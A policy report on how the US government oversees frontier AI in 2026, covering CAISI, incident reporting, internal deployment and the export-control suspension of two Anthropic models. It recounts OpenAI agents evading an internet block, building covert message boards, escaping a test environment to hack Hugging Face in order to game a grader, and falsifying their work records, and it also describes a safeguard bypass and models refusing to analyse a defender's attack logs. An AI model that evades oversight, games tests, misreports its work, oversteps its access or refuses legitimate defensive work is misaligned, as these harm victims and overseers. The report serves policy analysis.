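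Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could not abolish CAISI by executive order, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

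If 30 days is too short for testing, computing time is probably not the reason. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median pace on Zero Energy would take three weeks one after another, but a few days if testers ran them at the same time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs would come to about $2,000.

Preparing a test takes much longer than running it. Twenty months passed between the announcement of Scale's partnership with CAISI and the publication of DualChem. In 30 days, a prepared team could run its existing cyber tests, try several sets of tools and investigate the most worrying results. It could hardly build a good test for an unexpected skill, or recruit novices and measure how much the model helped them with a long task. A month of testing can reveal serious dangers, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

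The government may be able to do more than CAISI's budget would allow, because Order 14409 gives the main role to the NSA, a far larger agency. The NSA has not disclosed how many people work on these reviews. CAISI can also continue testing after a release under its own agreements, which is useful for a proprietary model because the developer can still change it.

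## What stays out of the government's sight

Officials who review a model before release see it for a few weeks, usually near the end of its development. They do not routinely see the months of training before that, how the company's own staff use the model, or what the developer changes after the test. They know even less about models from developers who do not take part in reviews, models that anyone can download, and dangers other than hacking.

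### Training in progress

Since Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal rule has required developers to report that they are training a large model. The August framework reportedly has them approach officials only shortly before release.

A model can cause trouble during training, before it has any customers, because developers now train models to act as agents, with software tools and long tasks to finish. OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its agents in July 2026 begins with training runs two months earlier. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, although OpenAI had blocked its access to the internet. It tried to get around the block and failed. On 12 May another agent was missing a file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, until they were using an internal software service as a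 message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 might have missed all of this. BIS could have asked about any safety matter, but it would have had to know what to ask. According to OpenAI, even in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

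The agents that built a new message board in July had trained while the old one was in use, so they may have picked up the habit during training. A tester given only the finished model could observe the habit but could not find its cause or tell whether the developer had removed that cause. METR, an independent testing group, wants outside investigators to check whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

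### Internal deployment

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work and put the models in a test environment without direct internet access. Agents escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and downloaded four private code repositories.

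METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that graded the test. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked.

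An internal research prototype caused most of the damage, and OpenAI (2026) said the company had never intended to release it. Order 14409 counts its access period back from a planned release, so a developer could comply fully without ever showing officials such a prototype. A compulsory review would have the same gap if it applied only to models that companies plan to release.

The other model in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly two days before the break-in began. The government had examined it before the release. That review of the product may have been sound, but it gave the government no control over what OpenAI did with the same model in its own test environment, with the filters off.

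Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the government most needs to see models that the public cannot use. Developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will usually be more capable than their products and may run with fewer safeguards. This capability gap could widen if companies use their best models to speed up their own research while withholding them from sale.

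The main counterargument is that a release exposes a model to millions of people, some of whom want to do harm, while a company can vet its staff. For deliberate misuse, a review before release comes at about the right time. But it comes too late if the model does something nobody asked for or a thief copies the weights, because both can happen as soon as a capable model exists. That makes internal deployment the most serious gap. With the other gaps, officials may review a model badly or only after its release, but a model used internally may never be released, so nothing would prompt a review.

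### How the government heard about the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and decided that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later.
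- On 16 July Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the attack itself, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in.
- On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack. It told the public the next day.

The first known notice to the government came from the victim. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays a Reuters investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters account had "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were, according to an extract on the link blog skybrian. OpenAI's own dates fit the reported delay, with a week between the end of the attack and the discovery that its agent was responsible.

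On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they relied on OpenAI's public posts and press reports for their account of what had happened.

OpenAI was talking to the government at the time, but about a model release. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on 28 July that the company was seeking approval to release its most powerful model. Another Axios story that day, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said this was the model that had just attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI said the same day that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack.

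The technical report later added that on 19 July a different internal model had taken control of some of OpenAI's own research systems. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but OpenAI said the two were distinct and had different later training. An official deciding whether to worry about Astra would have needed to know how much the models differed, and only OpenAI could provide that information.

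A duty to report serious security failures during internal tests might have helped. If it had covered the discovery of 5 July, officials could have heard about the problem six days before the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can report only what it knows. OpenAI's staff saw several pieces of the problem and did not connect them, and an official reading a short notice would probably not have done better.

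### Government websites, Anthropic and Meta

The government was also slow to learn about agents on its own websites. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site, apparently to look up school statistics. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified the traffic from public web archives. The requests included one crude hacking attempt, which failed. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the requests, and a spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services.

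The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. It found this while reviewing its models' unexpected behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The agencies therefore knew by 25 September at the latest. OpenAI found no use of the commission's passwords, no access to private data and no changes to the commission's systems. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), summarising the New York Times, says the company learned of its agents' activity on federal websites only long after it happened.

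The damage seems to have been slight. The delay is more worrying, because it could have happened even if officials were paying attention. Automated requests for public data routinely arrive in large numbers, and a website's owner cannot easily tell whose agent sent them. In the Education Department case, Cable and colleagues had a clue, because more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai". They do not confidently attribute similar failed attempts on Canada's national archive to OpenAI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents could stray into government systems.

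Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed one in which a model went beyond its test environment. The public learned of these cases from the companies' own announcements. Mascellino does not say who first spotted them or whether either company told officials before the public.

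All three companies deserve some credit for choosing to publish. But because publishing is voluntary, nobody can use the number of known incidents to estimate the total. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and if it also publishes them, it will look worse than a rival that does neither.

### Changes after a test

Even after officials thoroughly test a model and the developer releases it, the developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or rewrite the standing instructions it receives with every request. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer does not have to submit the changed model for retesting.

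Even changes that leave the weights alone can greatly alter a model's behavior. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same cyber evaluation. Adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. An official who tested only the ChatGPT version could have concluded that the model was far safer than it was in OpenAI's research environment. A developer could also undo much of the improvement by removing those instructions after a test.

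CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, which can cover later changes to a product, but the testers still need to know that something has changed. Developers adjust their products constantly, so a notice for every edit would be useless, but a notice when a model gains new tools or loses a safeguard would be fairly easy to write.

### Developers who stay out, and models from abroad

The developers that cooperate with the government are mostly the ones it already knows well. Meta, which reported one of the summer's incidents, is not among the five developers with CAISI testing agreements. Smaller companies may have less reason to volunteer and less money to spend on catching problems. Arnold and Llerena also point out that, under voluntary disclosure, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

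Officials can test an open-weight model without permission, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but only once its weights are public. Even then, they cannot see who uses it. The developer of a proprietary model has records of its customers' accounts and requests and can search them for signs of an attack. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such records with the developer.

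This independence also makes the models useful for defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with two of Anthropic's models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Restricting Chinese models could therefore hurt American defenders as well as attackers.

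Officials know least about foreign models in training or in use inside foreign companies. American reviews don't cover these models, so the government depends on intelligence work, published research and what other governments choose to share. Diplomacy with China is unlikely to add much soon. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on 2 October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. This lack of information matters more as foreign models improve. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes Chinese models as almost as good as the leading American ones, and cheaper.

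### Risks other than hacking

If officials apply the order's cyber test instead of the framework's reportedly broader one, a model could become much better at designing a pathogen without triggering a review.

This leaves some of the government's best expertise unused. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence among the things no private company can replicate. A company cannot lawfully check a model's answers against classified weapons research on its own, even if it hires good biologists. CAISI's agreements allow classified tests, but only with the developer's cooperation.

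A capability threshold also reveals little about how a model behaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed great skill, but skill alone would not have led them to attack. METR found that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also studied how to falsify the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the marking program would check those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. This is a problem for outside reviewers, who have to rely on such records to find out what happened.

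### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino describes the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
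2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord goes further than the June order in some ways. It applies during training, covers biological and chemical risks, and deals directly with models that break into other people's systems. A company that followed it would have a better chance of noticing an incident like July's.

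The accord does not oblige a company to tell the government anything. The company's reports go only to the board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no stated penalty for breaking it. Companies apparently may choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the deal "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

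The accord could still help officials indirectly. Officials often do not know what records a company has, but if the signatories keep their word, the government will know that each one has a file of audit findings. An agency could demand an auditor's report under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as long as that section remains in force.

In early October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group could bring together what different agencies know, but creating it does not require any company to report.

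### Why companies limit access

Developers have good reasons not to give the government everything. The best reason to withhold model weights is that every extra copy, including one on a federal server, gives thieves another target. OpenAI followed the same logic after the July incident, when it moved the prototype's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

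The usual answer is to bring the testers to the model, as in METR's investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises with access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and full reasoning. The investigation relied mainly on these records and the agents' messages, not a copy of the weights. The records were so long that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Government testers could work the same way, or a developer could run the model at a secure federal site under joint control. The first arrangement may expose classified questions to the company, and the second needs its own hardware and guards.

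Testers on site also depend on the company to choose the data they see. METR's team planned a two-day visit but went back twice, partly because the records it had received were incomplete. OpenAI provided a fuller set for the last visit. The investigation still did not cover the training incidents in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Trade secrets are a broader reason to withhold material, and harder to judge from outside. A model's written reasoning can reveal how the developer trained it, and a rival could use enough of it to train a competing model. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed some figures. METR paraphrased the rest and said that, except where it noted otherwise, the cuts contained nothing important to its conclusions. This seems a reasonable compromise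 for a public report, but trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to keep the same material from officials who have a legal duty of confidentiality.

Companies also fear that leaks could reveal a launch date or an unfixed flaw, or embarrass them before they know what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest clear confidentiality rules and, for less urgent matters, periodic reports that combine incidents and leave out names. After a serious incident, a company could send a short notice immediately and the details once it had the problem under control. Combined reports would protect companies well, but officials could not tell from them which developer had a dangerous model.

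Independent auditors could examine sensitive material and pass on only their conclusions. This works if the auditor is free to displease the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted the kind of access that federal investigators get after a plane crash, by law if necessary, which would mean investigators no longer depended on being invited back.

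Secrecy can also create security risks. OpenAI suffered a breach in 2023 and told neither the FBI nor the public, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which relays a New York Times report. The company may have been right that the breach was minor, but officials could not check. A company can disclose that a break-in happened, when it happened and whose systems it affected without revealing its weights or training methods.

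## Export controls and the suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models. Within hours, nobody could use either. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. It did not rely on the order, which gives it no power over releases.

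### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for a jet engine.

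A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States, so emailing a drawing to Berlin is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The reasoning is that the person can take the knowledge home. With a few exceptions, such as refugees, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which includes a German programmer on a work visa.

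The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. An American shop can sell a foreign student a word processor without the sale counting as an export, but the company that wrote the program may need a licence to show her sensitive source code.

Most items can leave the country without a licence. BIS requires one if the item is on its control list and the destination is sensitive, or if the buyer or intended use is dangerous. The January 2025 export framework added some model weights to the list, but the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May. A rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So in June 2026 the department was not enforcing any listing for frontier models and needed another way to require a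 licence.

### Is-informed letters

BIS can inform a single company by letter that a specified export now needs a licence. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a rule, and the government does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. The letters usually concern particular customers.

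The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences (S&P Global, 2026). A company that wilfully ignores a letter's licence requirement commits a crime. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Courts have little power to review the department's decisions on export controls. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision because it is arbitrary or lacks evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from this kind of review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, although judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national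 security. Anthropic would therefore have had great difficulty getting a court to consider whether its model was really dangerous, but a better chance of getting it to consider whether letting a Canadian use the model was an export.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners that used it to defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

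Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the administration. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the models, and one of them told Axios that the attempt had failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum and frantic calls between the company and the White House.

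The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

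The dispute lasted until the end of the month:

- 14 June: dozens of cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders".
- 18 June: two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.
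- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.
- 26 June: Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He did not mention Fable 5.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

To get this result, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

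Lutnick's final letter also records three promises by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented Legion, so it is hardly neutral, but its description of the letter's gaps is specific. Legion dropped its case once the models were available again, and no court ruled on the directive.

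### What officials knew

Lutnick wrote in his letter that there was a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how this could happen. Officials and their allies gave other reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes.

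These reasons would call for different responses. A better filter would fix the bypass but would not protect weak government networks. The bypass also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, because its users already had a version with fewer safeguards and did not need a bypass. Fear of Chinese access, or of what the model could do for any user, would explain that better.

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned in its first statement. But every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude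 Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in ending the suspension. But its claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and the cybersecurity executives backed the company's position. If the claim is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from another model that evening. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict the other models.

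In July, Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. Anthropic, however, says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards strong, it is unclear what evaluation supported the decision.

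The House members' questions in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) are a good guide to what the department had left unexplained. They asked:

- who had evaluated the model, and with what results
- whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether officials had tested them against the same standard
- whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem first
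- what it would take to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

Anthropic satisfied officials with a new classifier and a set of promises. But the department does not seem to have published its evaluation, and the detailed terms of the promises are also secret.

### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5's weights did not leave the servers that Anthropic and its cloud providers control. A customer in Toronto typed a question and got text back. The letter treated this in the same way as shipping the weights abroad, but the legal case for controlling these activities differs a good deal:

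| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in London | The weights | Almost certainly |
| A French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office works on the weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A user in Moscow gets Fable 5 to write working attack code | The code | Arguably, if the code is controlled technology |
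| A lawyer in Toronto gets Fable 5 to summarise a contract | The summary | Only if access to a model is itself an export |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the best-known defence of the department's authority, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Three days after the directive, before the letter was public, he called the legal framework "facially plausible". He thought export law applied most clearly to the weights. But a control on the weights would affect only foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic might need to repair its safeguards.

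Rozenshtein suggested that export controls could apply to customers' use of a model if its answers count as technology. If Fable 5 explains how to build a tool for breaking into computers, and the rules control that kind of tool, the explanation is arguably information "necessary" to develop it. Sending the explanation to Moscow would be an ordinary export, because the text crosses a border.

This argument supports a ban on some answers, but most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export, so he was less supportive of the directive than the word "plausible" suggests.

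The Harvard Law Review essay, published after the letter became public, is more sceptical. It notes that the letter names the two models but not their answers, and doesn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. It also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Fable 5's customers never see its weights, design or source code.

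The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. It would be odd to treat every conversation with a model as an export because the model can be laboriously copied that way.

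BIS's own advisory opinions are the biggest problem for the department. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website after the directive. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill, which was still pending in June, is fairly weak evidence by itself that BIS lacks that power, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

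BIS was more cautious in its November 2026 rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to such companies. The rule also applies if a data centre already has the chips and later begins to provide that much computing to such companies. It therefore reaches remote use, but by controlling the chips, which are physical items on the control list. It offers little support for treating a customer's conversation with a model as an export in itself.

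Even if remote use were an export, the letter's two legal grounds would not fit well. One is a rule about military intelligence services in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It was useful here because it lets BIS demand a licence for any item covered by the regulations, even one that is not on the control list. But the directive also kept the models from users outside those countries, such as British hospitals and Canadian lawyers. The department could argue that a Chinese agent can easily open an account through a friendly country. That risk is real, but the same argument would extend a rule about a few countries to the whole world whenever a product is online.

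The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the section requires for identifying such technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

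Anthropic might also have pointed out that the regulations exempt published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, but it seems weak for Fable 5, because Anthropic sells access to the model and has not published its weights.

The department would probably have won a case about foreign engineers who work with the weights, and it had a respectable argument about answers that contain attack code. Its case for cutting off ordinary foreign customers was weak, but those customers were the reason Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone.

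### The case for acting at once

A company with great technical skill and a large financial interest in Anthropic's success had told officials that the safeguards on a very capable hacking model had a flaw. The model had been on sale for three days and was available to hundreds of millions of people. According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

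If the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, criminals could have used it to collect working attacks within days, before a thorough evaluation was finished, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not have taken those attacks back. A suspension, by contrast, is easy to reverse. Officials also had some reason to be vague in public, because others could have learned the technique from a detailed explanation. And Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous this class of model was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

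This is a good argument for a short emergency stop, but a less convincing one for 18 days. Anthropic's engineers could have quickly compared Fable 5 with other models, and so could officials, with help from CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could also have kept the details from the public while sharing them with Anthropic, which needed them to fix the hole.

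The suspension also hurt security, because companies that had been using the models to find flaws in their own software had to stop, while attackers could keep using whatever tools they already had. Some critics doubted that security was the real motive, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". The published evidence doesn't establish the motive.

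### An export tool for a safety problem

Anthropic obeyed the directive within hours. Officials did not have to propose a rule, consult other departments or persuade a judge before issuing it. No other power used against a frontier model so far has affected its availability as quickly.

Export law restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. Under the letter, an American criminal could lawfully have used Fable 5 with the bypass, but a French engineer at Anthropic could not have worked on the repair. The shutdown protected everyone from the bypass only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality.

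A developer that could check nationality might respond to a similar letter by blocking foreigners and leaving every American able to exploit the flaw. Such checks would be difficult: Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that they would have to cover people who log in directly, other companies' products, and automated agents that send requests to the model. But developers now have a strong reason to build them. If they succeed, the next directive would harm American customers less, but it would also do less to stop misuse inside the United States.

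Export controls also gave officials no direct way to order Anthropic to retrain its classifier, watch suspicious accounts more closely or switch off only the model's cyber skills. BIS can in principle attach conditions to a licence, but it cannot process applications for millions of individual users. The exemptions of 26 June softened the ban only for people added to a list. Officials got the new classifier they wanted through negotiation, while the models were offline.

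Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it, using its temporary category for sensitive items not yet on its control list. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a licence. That would address the complaint of Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush and criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a post reported by CyberScoop. It would not settle whether remote use is an export, and it would still regulate foreigners' access instead of safety. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the difficulty arises because the system was built to control things, but what crosses the border is the ability to use a model.

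The directive may influence developers even if the department never sends another. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary order, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that doubts the department's legal authority still has to decide whether to spend months challenging that authority in court while its best product is offline.

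## Purchasing power and informal pressure

Officials can also influence a developer without giving it a legal order. A federal agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts certain contract terms. It can stop buying from a developer altogether and, under some laws, keep the developer's products out of other contractors' government work. Officials who help choose early-access partners affect how soon a developer can sell to its best customers. An official can also ask for a delay, leaving the company to consider what might happen if it refuses.

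### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the export directive took Anthropic's newest models offline, but instead gave it to a small group of partners. In a launch statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Sam Altman, its chief executive, began a post about the change with "Bad news" and promised general availability "as fast as we can". On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

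The delay lasted 13 days. OpenAI's statement mentions a request but no legal power. If OpenAI had refused, however, the Commerce Department could have sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and OpenAI would have had to contest it while its product was offline.

OpenAI may have delayed the release for reasons other than fear of a letter. It may have been persuaded by Anthropic's reasons for limiting the release of Mythos in April. It also sold AI services to the Defense Department for use on classified systems, which gave it a reason to keep the department satisfied as a customer. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay itself, but it doesn't show which of these reasons was decisive.

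### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The government put much harsher pressure on Anthropic, in a dispute that began over contract terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had passed an 18-month security vetting and had a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce either ban.

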